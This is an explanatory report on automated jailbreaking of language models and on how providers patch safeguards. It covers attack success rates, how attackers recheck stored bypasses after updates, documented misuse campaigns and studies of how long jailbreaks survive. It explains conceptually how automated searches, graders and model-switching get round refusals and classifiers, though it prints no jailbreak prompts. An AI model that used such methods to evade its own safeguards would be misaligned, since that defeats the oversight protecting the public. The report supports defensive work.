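# Automated jailbreaking, rechecks after a patch, and how AI providers should patch

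## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what a patch is

Providers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak, or bypass, is an input, or a way of making inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Users wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Attackers can now automate much of the search, and after a provider changes its model or safeguards, they can rerun the software to check whether an old bypass still works. A patch is any change a provider makes to its model or safeguards to stop a known bypass.

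### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a hospital kitchen runs a chatbot for its cooks and forbids it to give out dessert recipes. One cook finds a narrow jailbreak, an odd wording that gets the chatbot to give the recipe for lemon tart but doesn't work for any other dessert. Another cook finds a universal jailbreak, a paragraph that works when placed in front of any dessert request, and pins it to the noticeboard. Any cook who reads it can then get any dessert recipe until somebody changes the chatbot.

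Published definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ in breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the word to added text that works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, requires only that a strategy work on most of the target questions within one domain, such as chemical and biological weapons. A provider that says nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore needs to state which definition it is using.

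Narrow jailbreaks are far easier to find. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of a public challenge for red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past the company's safeguards. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic later deployed different safeguards, so these times may not apply to its products.

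Some jailbreaks barely matter. Providers often set their safeguards to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak as minor if it gets no further than that margin. For example, the kitchen's chatbot might refuse to discuss sweet potato soup because it sounds like pudding. This is a false positive, meaning that the safeguard has blocked a harmless request, so a jailbreak that gets the soup recipe does no damage.

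### The layers a request meets

No provider relies on a single safeguard. OpenAI trains its models to refuse, runs safety classifiers, and later detects abusers and acts against them. xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists safety training, standing instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. Combining safeguards this way is called defence in depth. Every layer has holes, and the provider hopes that they do not line up. The layers differ mainly in the information available to each.

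The first layer of protection is refusal training. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers also collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, which is called adversarial training. The trained model has access to the whole conversation, while some later layers have only part of it. But it usually has no reliable information about who the user is, and none about whether other accounts are sending the same request. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training methods of this kind are not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. One reason given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. New examples are plentiful, and the same report mentions a crowdsourcing project that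 gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, so it has to judge the request without seeing the answer. An output classifier reads the answer, but it can miss harm that is clear only when the answer is read with the question. To address this, Cunningham and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. Red-teamers found 2 serious bypasses in 226,000 queries against this design, compared with 13 in 695,000 against a pair of classifiers that read inputs and outputs separately. That is about half the rate, but two bypasses are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

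These safeguards can't establish who is making a request. Security professionals break into systems under contract, and their requests can look just like a criminal's. Anthropic says of its own cybersecurity classifiers that the two cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Providers can get this information through access controls, by checking a customer's identity and purpose and then opening or closing parts of the service accordingly. But the check covers the customer and not each request, so it fails if someone steals an approved customer's credentials or if the customer was dishonest from the start.

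Providers review logs after the answer has gone out, so review cannot take an answer back. But because nobody is waiting for a reply, the provider can use slower, more capable classifiers. It can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests or accounts (batch-level monitoring), whereas the earlier layers check one exchange at a time. Logs are one of the places where a provider can discover a bypass that nobody has reported.

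The last measure is the account ban, which stops one user but leaves the bypass working for everyone else who has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that enforcement against suspicious users can hinder useful safety research, because researchers and attackers leave similar traces when they probe a model.

All of this assumes the provider runs the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, the logs or the account system, and can often train away the refusals.

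### Why patching a model is not like patching software

Software security has an established routine for fixing flaws, and it works especially well for SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary field of a web form, and a badly written site executes them. Programmers prevent this by writing the query so that the database can never treat the contents of the field as a command. The fault is in a specific place in the code, and the fix works for every possible input, including inputs that no attacker has thought of yet. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this case to show that language models lack an equivalent fix.

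A refusal has no such location. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes these models, which makes their flaws harder to pin down. During training, a model learns from many examples an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. A jailbreak is a point, or a whole region, where that boundary is in the wrong place. To patch it, the provider trains the model again with more examples, which moves the boundary. The kitchen might train its chatbot on thirty requests for lemon tart, each paired with a refusal. The chatbot would then refuse requests for lemon tart, but it may still answer one for lime tart, and it may become unhelpful to a cook who asks about lemon chicken.

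Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *PatchBench*. They collected prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from small open models, and for each prompt generated 19 harmful rewordings and 10 harmless neighbours that shared its structure or its vocabulary. Even before any patch, the four models in the main test refused between 18 and 40 percent of the harmful rewordings, so rewording a request they had answered was sometimes enough to make them refuse it. The researchers then applied four patching methods, all of which adjust a model's internal signals while it runs. Depending on the method and the model, the patched models still failed to refuse between 4 and 42 percent of the harmful rewordings, and they refused between 4 and 72 percent of the harmless neighbours, compared with at most 3 percent before patching.

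Standard tests can miss such damage. After one patch to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmless neighbours it refused rose from 3 to 29 percent, but its score on a common test of general knowledge fell by only 0.07 points. These percentages come from small models and one family of patches, so they are not a reliable guide to a commercial system with several layers of safeguards. The same pattern has appeared in a commercial system, though. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 to block a reported bypass of its Fable 5 model, the new version blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

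*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. Its patch is a short string of learned numbers, about 0.003 percent of the size of the model in one case, which a customer places in front of every input. Training adjusts the string so that the old model's answers resemble those of a safer one. In the paper's tests, the patch substantially reduced toxic and biased text. It can be delivered like a software patch, because it is small, a vendor can ship it between major releases, and the customer does not have to replace the model. Unlike a software fix, however, it makes bad answers less likely across the board without eliminating any particular fault.

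Patching a learned boundary can have wider benefits than patching program code. A fix for one software flaw rarely closes another, but according to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, defending against one category of jailbreak can also defend against categories absent from the training data. Improving safety also doesn't always make a model refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, though this compares two models rather than one model before and after a patch. A fix can therefore do more or less than its developers intended, so they need to measure its effects.

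### Where a patch can go

A provider can make the change in five places:

- Model training: teach the model itself to refuse the bypass and inputs like it.
- Classifier: retrain the system that screens inputs and outputs, or lower the score at which it blocks.
- Filter rule: block a fixed word, phrase or format.
- System prompt: add to the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.
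- Account action: restrict or ban the accounts that use the bypass.

Filter rules are the most like a software fix and the easiest to get around. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. He is writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes, but the objection applies equally to a user who types a jailbreak.

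A company that hosts its own model can give every user a fix at once, whereas a developer that has released its model's weights can publish a fixed version but cannot make anyone install it.

### The patch cycle and its measures

CNAS has proposed a standing process by which the US government would handle jailbreak reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, have proposed an independent clearing house. Both start with intake and grading and run through to disclosure. Inside a provider, the patch cycle has these steps:

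1. Learn of the bypass, from an outside report, a red team or the logs.
2. Reproduce it, and try variants of it on the provider's other models.
3. Rank it against the other open bypasses.
4. Choose where to make the fix, and build it.
5. Test the fix on the bypass, on close variants, and on harmless requests that resemble it.
6. Release it on every product that uses the model.
7. Watch for the bypass to return.

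The last step continues indefinitely because an attacker can recheck, which means trying a known bypass again after the provider has changed something. An unrelated update may have made the bypass work again. The defender's counterpart is the regression test, which reruns the known bypasses after every change to check that they are still blocked.

One of the two measures of how well the cycle works is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the prohibited output. A grader, which can be a person or a program, decides which attempts count as successes. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, had a language model list the details that a harmful answer would contain, and counted a response as harmful if it covered at least half as many of them as a model without safeguards did. A different threshold would have given a different rate for the same responses.

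Graders also make mistakes. If *p* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured rate = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If a patch has brought the true rate down to 1 percent, and the grader has *t* at 90 percent and *f* at 2 percent, the measured rate is about 2.9 percent, and false positives make up more than two thirds of it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that *t* and *f* can differ from one target system to the next, so the same grader can overstate the rate on one and understate it on another. A model before and after a patch counts as two systems in this sense, so part of an apparent improvement may come from a change in the grader's error rates.

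A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker is software, which can make many more attempts than a person. If attempts are independent, a bypass that works one time in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

The other quantity is the exposure window, the time from when attackers can use a bypass until the provider reliably blocks it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The forecast left out bypasses that circulate privately. Providers have trouble measuring the window because they know when a report arrived and when the fix went live, but usually not when the first attacker had a working bypass. The time to fix, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published for each model, can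 therefore understate the exposure.

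## What attackers automate and what is known of their tools

Court filings, provider reports and security companies have described attackers who test safeguards systematically. There is much less on record about attackers who test them again after a patch.

### The parts of an automated system

Suppose a cook in the hospital kitchen writes a program to extract dessert recipes from the chatbot. The program sends a request, checks whether the reply contains a recipe, saves the wording and the result, and tries another wording. Automated jailbreak systems vary widely in sophistication, but they have the same parts: something that proposes attempts, a target, a grader and a record. The automated red teams that providers run against their own models have these parts too.

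The prompts that an automated attack tries can come from a fixed list copied from a forum, a program that alters earlier attempts, or another language model. A fixed list eventually runs out, but a program or model that uses the results of earlier attempts can build on the prompts that came closest to working, so its attempts tend to improve.

Attackers have to get past a service's classifiers and account checks as well as the model, so an attempt that works on a bare copy of the model may fail on the commercial product. They also need an account or an API key, a string of characters that identifies a paying customer when a program sends requests. Bans and identity checks make this access more expensive, but well-funded attackers can replace it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign, which the company attributes to Alibaba, that used nearly 5,000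 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. If an attacker uses a stolen key, the ban applies to the customer it was stolen from.

The simplest grader only checks for a refusal, and some services make that easy. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from its lawsuit against people it accuses of reselling access to its AI services, explains that its Azure OpenAI Service responds to a prohibited request with an error if it rejects the prompt, or a marker if it has filtered part of the answer. Honest developers need these messages so that their products can handle blocked requests, but an attacker's software can read them too.

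A reply without a refusal may still be vague, wrong or off topic, so a more careful grader checks whether the answer contains what the attacker wanted. This grader is often another language model, and it makes the same two kinds of error as a provider's grader. If it is too lenient, the attacker records bypasses that don't work.

### Why a recheck is cheap

An attacker who has recorded which prompts worked doesn't have to search again after an update. If the cook's program tried 2,000 wordings and found 20 that worked, it only has to resend those 20. Trying each five times takes 100 requests, a twentieth of the original search. A record saves even more work when bypasses are hard to find. The universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's public challenge each took more than 30 hours to find, but resending a finished prompt takes minutes.

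The grader saves labour because nobody has to read the replies after every update. The program can run every night, and the attacker needs to look only when a result changes.

Chance complicates the reading of a recheck, because many bypasses work only some of the time. Suppose a bypass succeeded with probability *q* before an update. If the update changed nothing relevant, and the tries are independent, then

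chance that *n* tries all fail = (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a bypass worked four times in five, three straight failures would happen by bad luck less than 1 percent of the time, so after three failed requests the attacker can be fairly sure that something has changed. An attacker whose bypass worked one time in a hundred needs about 300 straight failures to bring the chance of bad luck down to 5 percent. Attackers therefore learn soonest about patches to their most reliable bypasses. For the same reason, a handful of blocked attempts in a provider's regression tests is weak evidence that a patch has stopped a bypass that seldom worked before.

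A run of failures shows that something has changed, but not what. The provider may have patched the bypass, released an unrelated update that happened to break it, or restricted the account. A record of many bypasses helps narrow down the cause. If one of an attacker's 20 bypasses stops working while the rest still work, the provider has probably patched that one. If all 20 stop at once, the provider may have made a broader change or blocked the attacker.

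So a provider can't hide a patch from an attacker who rechecks, although keeping quiet about it may slow down attackers who don't. Rechecking is also risky for the attacker, because the requests pass through the provider's servers and leave traces there.

### What an attacker can do after a failed recheck

After a patch, varying the old bypass usually takes the least effort. This is more likely to work if the patch was narrow, since a patched model may still fail to refuse some rewordings, as in the *PatchBench* experiments. If variations fail, the attacker can start a new search, which takes about as much effort as the first, or more if the patch made the whole system harder to bypass.

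The attacker can also send the request to another model. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, access to AI models in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The developers found that Claude's safety classifiers annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

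The developers later added an automated test to run before releasing a new version. The test sent the platform requests that Claude normally rejects, and it failed if they reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. It was an attacker's version of a regression test, though it checked the platform's routing and not whether Claude's safeguards had changed. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its case studies intended harm.

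An attacker who changes models may have to accept a worse one. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these models gave substantially less help than a more capable one would have. A patch can therefore reduce the harm even when the attacker gets an answer from another model.

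### Documented testing of safeguards

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images, and later found that the keys were stolen. It sued ten unnamed people that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of the defendants and describes how the network divided the work. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often with several tiers of service and payment. Users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on.

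According to the complaint, the network's software detected and reported whether Microsoft's service had rejected a prompt for violating its content policy. Requests passed through an intermediary server, which logged the filter's results whenever no image came back, so the defendants had a simple grader and a record. Microsoft alleges that these features and the stolen access let them work out ways around its filters. People seem to have written the prompts, since users typed them into a simple interface. These are one party's allegations, and they do not describe anyone retesting a bypass after Microsoft had changed a filter.

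Anthropic's report describes a larger and more systematic test. Some AI developers collect Claude's answers in bulk without permission to train their own models, which Anthropic calls illicit distillation. They especially want Claude's reasoning traces, the working it produces before answering, and Anthropic has measures to stop them from getting these. One such developer sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the traces. The vast majority failed, but the developer then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

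To do that, the developer must have graded the results and kept a record of them, so this case comes close to a complete automated search. But the developer wanted training data, not the weapons instructions or malicious code that most safeguards exist to block. Anthropic adds that these developers came up with more techniques as its countermeasures improved, so they were clearly adapting to changes in the defences. They could have noticed the changes through deliberate rechecks or because their campaigns had stopped producing usable data.

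*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), from the security vendor Cato Networks, describes the best-known case of a criminal building a product on jailbreaks. On 13 March 2026, a Russian-speaking actor who uses the name Trim posted on a Russian-language cybercrime forum a tutorial on bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards. The tutorial pointed readers to a grey-market seller of API keys, at $4 each, and listed models from several other developers to use if Claude refused. One of these backups was a model with its refusals removed, running on a rented server.

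On 21 June, Trim returned with a platform that scans websites for security flaws. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and another developer's model with fourteen conventional scanning tools, and could reportedly assess a site in under ten minutes.

Most of this account rests on Trim's own forum posts. Trim's claim that one of the methods worked 90 percent of the time is advertising rather than a measurement, although another forum member replied to confirm the methods. Maor describes the platform as a commercial product, but at launch Trim was offering free access to the first fifty testers and looking for partners to help make money from it, so it is unclear whether anybody had paid. Cato also benefits commercially when such threats look serious. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the tutorial to 31 March, but it summarizes Cato's research and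 so is not a second source.

Cato's account does not show Trim rechecking bypasses after a patch. Trim had a good reason to recheck them, because a product that depends on a bypass stops working when the bypass does. Trim may therefore have done so, but this is an inference from its incentives, and it could instead have kept the product running by switching to its reserve models.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found "defense evasion" in 84.4 percent of them. In the classification they used, this term covers techniques for getting past a victim's defences, such as disguising malicious files or disabling security software. The figure therefore does not show how many of the accounts tried to jailbreak Claude.

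### Counter-antivirus services

Malware authors have long had a similar problem. Antivirus companies keep updating their products to detect new malware, and an author wants to know whether they detect a particular program yet. Counter-antivirus services sell this information by scanning a customer's file with many antivirus products and reporting which ones detect it. These services are the closest precedent for a market in checking whether defenders have begun to stop a particular attack.

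*The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, is a history of one of the largest counter antivirus services. Scan4You started in 2009 and checked files against more than 35 antivirus products. A single scan cost 15 cents, and 100,000 scans cost $30 a month. Customers could automate their checks, and smaller services resold them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Scan4You had at least thousands of users. One of them developed Citadel, a strain of malware that infected over 11 million computers, and built Scan4You's checks into the Citadel toolkit.

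Trend Micro discovered the service through checks that closely resembled rechecks. In 2012, it was following a group that spread malware through a series of web addresses. Minutes before the group started using new addresses, someone using computers in Latvia checked whether Trend Micro's products already blocked them. The same computers sent similar checks every day.

Scan4You promised its users that it would not send reports to antivirus developers, but each check of a web address against Trend Micro's list went to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro logged these checks for years and shared its findings with the FBI, and in 2017 police arrested two of the service's administrators.

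In the weeks after Scan4You went offline, use of its main remaining competitor stayed roughly flat. Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using such services. That may be too optimistic, because Trend Micro could observe only services that sent checks to its servers, and it had found that some experienced criminal groups ran private ones.

Counter-antivirus services also outlasted Scan4You. In May 2025, Dutch, American and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest such services in the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that the authorities seized four domains on 27 May, after making undercover purchases and finding links to known ransomware groups. The syndicate behind the domains also sold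 "crypting", which alters malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. Customers could use the two services together to alter a program, check it, and repeat until nothing detected it.

AI agents can now run that cycle in place of a customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage operation whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state activity. The operators used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected their malware. When a product had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to repeat this until it was undetected. The operators then prepared the new version for live use.

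This operation had every element of an automated recheck: a stored tool, a test of whether the defenders had caught up, and a response when they had. However, it involved malware detection rather than jailbreaks. Anthropic also qualifies the general lesson, writing that attackers can "at least in theory" get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Jailbreaks differ from malware in ways that affect whether a similar market would develop. A malware author has to get past whichever antivirus product the victim has installed, so it is worth paying to check against 35 of them. A jailbreaker chooses the target and needs only one sufficiently capable model to answer. Running a counter-antivirus service also involves the tedious work of keeping dozens of antivirus products installed and up to date, while rechecking a jailbreak takes an account and a short program. Many attackers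 could therefore be rechecking jailbreaks even if nobody sells this as a service.

Jailbreakers have a harder time testing in secret than malware authors do. A counter-antivirus service can run most antivirus products on its own machines and stop them from sending data back to their makers. Nobody outside the provider can run a hosted model this way, so the provider can see every recheck, just as Trend Micro could see Scan4You's checks of web addresses.

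### Direct evidence of rechecks after a patch

Direct evidence of rechecks is weak, because none of the cases above shows an attacker storing a set of jailbreaks, running them again after a provider's patch, and acting on the result. People believe attackers do this because it costs little and because malware authors have done something similar for more than fifteen years.

The lack of documented cases is only slight evidence that rechecks are rare. Attackers have no reason to publicise them, and a failed recheck looks to the provider like any other blocked request unless someone compares it with the bypasses already patched. Providers could learn much about how common rechecks are from their own logs, by counting how often requests that match a patched bypass still arrive and checking whether the number jumps after each new update.

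## How long bypasses survive model updates

Nobody has established how long a typical bypass lasts. In the best-documented case, prompts shared online worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but most failed on the November version. Methods for producing new prompts have tended to last longer than individual prompts. Most of the repeated tests were run in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now obsolete, and few have been run on current ones.

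### Prompts shared online in 2023

In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because their posters had labelled them that way.

Most of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once, but 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. The researchers also grouped the prompts by similar wording into 131 "communities". About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The 11 largest circulated for an average of 208 days.

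These figures measure how long people kept sharing and revising prompts, not necessarily how long the prompts worked. People can keep posting a prompt after it stops working, and a group can last because its members keep changing the wording. The text of jailbreak prompts was longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released more secure versions of ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get past the new safeguards, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

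Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and another 129 from the smaller ones. They combined these prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited and tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
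|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered anyway.

On the November version, 71 percent of the prompts from the large groups, including the ones that had worked best before, succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. But three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI may have missed them because fewer people used them, though the study did not test this.

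Attaching one of these prompts to a prohibited question also made the November version less likely to answer it. The model even refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, when the researchers attached a blocked prompt. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. If so, it was reacting more to the wording of the prompts than to the harm in the questions. Reworded versions of the best prompts succeeded up to 86 percent of the time, so the safeguard had not blocked the approach they used.

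### Biweekly tests in 2024

Tests run months apart leave it unclear when a bypass stopped working. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) shortened the interval by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 biweekly. They used 160 prohibited questions and compared several broad kinds of attack.

The results for GPT-3.5 changed sharply on 16 February 2024, when OpenAI switched the model's default version. Human-written prompts largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise a request. Methods in which software keeps revising a prompt stayed relatively stable. GPT-4 kept the same default version throughout, and only two attacks on it became less effective, both slightly. GPT-4 is therefore a rough control, which supports the view that the new version caused the drop on GPT-3.5.

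The methods that stayed stable can produce new prompts for each target. The paper's account of the biweekly tests does not specify whether the researchers generated new prompts in every round or reused old ones. Either way, the results show that the methods still worked after the update. If the researchers reused old prompts, the results also show, more surprisingly, that those prompts still worked.

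According to Chu and colleagues, developers who asked OpenAI for GPT-3.5 without naming a version received the June 2023 version until 16 February 2024. By then, the November version, which blocked most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, had existed for more than three months. Any product that relied on the default stayed exposed during that time, unless its developer had added other safeguards. So how long products stay exposed depends on when customers start using a fix as well as when the provider builds it.

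### Newer versions are not always more resistant

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) used three automated jailbreak methods to compare how often successive versions of several models refused. The researchers have since extended the study to later versions.

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant, and its January 2024 successor was weaker. OpenAI's default skipped the November version, going straight from June 2023 to January 2024. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was the most resistant to all three methods, but the next version, from April, did worse against one of them than any earlier version tested. For GPT-4o, the newest version was generally the most resistant.

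Results for Meta's Llama models were also mixed. The small chat version of Llama 3 resisted two of the methods better than its Llama 2 counterpart did, but was more vulnerable to the third. An average over the three could have hidden that decline.

A provider may weaken a safeguard because it interferes with ordinary tasks. Of the three versions of GPT-3.5 compared, the November 2023 version resisted jailbreaks best but was the worst at sorting text into categories. On one test of whether a sentence was positive or negative, it scored 19 percent, compared with 87 percent for the previous version and 74 percent for the next. It often failed simply because it did not answer in the required format. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may have contributed to the low scores, but they could not inspect the model to check. If they are right, a provider that loosens a safeguard to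 make its model more useful could make old bypasses work again.

The study's weekly tests measured errors in classifying text, not jailbreaks. Its jailbreak results only compare named versions, so they don't show what happened between them.

### Surviving prompts and surviving methods

A stored prompt stops being useful to an attacker once the model reliably refuses it. A method for generating prompts can survive a patch that blocks every prompt it has produced so far, because an attacker can run it again on the patched model and may find wordings that the patch does not cover.

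Suppose the hospital kitchen has logged 100 prompts that got dessert recipes out of its chatbot. One cook's program generated them all by rewriting requests in many ways. Before the patch, one in ten of the program's rewrites worked. The kitchen retrains the chatbot and resends the 100 prompts, and only five still work. It reports that the patch has cut successful attacks by 95 percent.

The cook then runs the program again. On the patched chatbot, eight in every hundred new rewrites work, compared with ten before. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 rewrites works was

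1 − 0.90<sup>50</sup> = 99.5 percent

before the patch, and is now

1 − 0.92<sup>50</sup> = 98.5 percent.

The cook can still get a recipe for lemon tart in an afternoon. The kitchen's figure is correct for the stored prompts, but the program's success rate has fallen by only 20 percent. Even if the patch had blocked all 100 stored prompts, the cook could have run the program again and been no worse off.

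The choice of prompts makes the 95 percent look better than it is. The log included only prompts that had worked on the old chatbot, so the success rate of these 100 started at 100 percent and could only go down. If the kitchen also used them to retrain the chatbot, it tested the patch on its own training examples. A fairer comparison would run the program on both the old and new chatbots, with the same number of attempts on each.

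The stored prompts are still worth testing because a patch might defeat the program almost completely but leave five of its old prompts working, and anyone who has those five doesn't need the program. Results for both the stored prompts and the program should therefore be reported.

Anthropic's retrained Fable 5 classifier blocked over 99 percent of test cases, which is more reassuring if those cases included newly made prompts than if they were all copies of the reported ones.

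A method that still works after a patch may be harder to use. If the share of rewrites that work falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many attempts, and the provider has more chances to notice the attack. How long this delays the attacker affects how fast the provider has to patch.

### Prompts that stop working by accident

A stored prompt can also fail after an unrelated update. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of this happens by chance. They gave 150 small models the same safety training and tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model. Some of the models differed only in the order of their later training examples. Others also came from separate runs of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

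The researchers called a prompt reliable if a model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. When two models differed only in the order of their later training, 75 percent of the prompts that were reliable on one were also reliable on the second. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, this fell to 61 percent. The remaining prompts were not reliable on the second model, even though nobody had tried to block any of them in particular.

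Most of the prompts that no longer counted as reliable probably still worked some of the time. For the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, average success was less than 1 percent lower on a model with reordered later training and about 7 percent lower on one from a separate pretraining run. Part of the apparent loss therefore comes from the strict cut-off, since a prompt that slips from nine successes in ten to eight falls below it.

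The order of the two models in a pair is arbitrary, so on average a retrained model gains as many reliable prompts as it loses. A provider that tests only the prompts that worked on its old model will miss the gains. To catch them, it could add some prompts that failed on the old model to its regression tests.

The ranking of attacks changed too. The test covered 91 templates, which are fixed texts that an attacker can wrap around different requests. When the later training was reordered, the most effective template stayed the same in 67 percent of model pairs, compared with only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. A provider that moves to a newly pretrained model should therefore not assume that its old list of the most dangerous bypasses still applies.

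These models had only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and no separate classifiers protected them, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the study does show that providers need a comparison to tell how much of a drop in the success of stored prompts comes from the patch. A provider that has the resources can retrain the model once with the patch and once without it, and attribute only the difference to the patch.

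### Tests of newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to follow one set of bypasses through a series of known patches to a current commercial model. Some recent work instead compares different models or versions, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) examines how well detectors work as the jailbreaks in circulation change.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1) using 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI models from different companies graded the apparent successes, and an attempt counted only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

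Fixed templates had almost stopped working. They succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. A method that revises its prompts based on the model's replies succeeded for 8.5 percent of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent on Fable 5. The gap is partly because the revising method can use many prompts in one attempt, while a template uses only one. Even so, an attacker who could rerun this method was much better off than one with only the templates.

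Chu and colleagues had already tested the revising method in their 2024 study, where it succeeded 71 percent of the time against GPT-4. Franco's results show that it still worked on some requests about two years later, against models with much more safety training. Franco's success rates were much lower, but they do not measure how much less effective the method has become, because they come from a different company's models, different questions and a stricter panel of graders.

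Franco also found that the newest of the three models, Fable 5.1, was the least resistant. The two methods tested on all three models had a success rate of 5.8 percent on Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent on Fable 5 and 8.2 percent on Fable 5.1. However, the revising method's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2 percent on Fable 5 to 5.5 percent on Fable 5.1.

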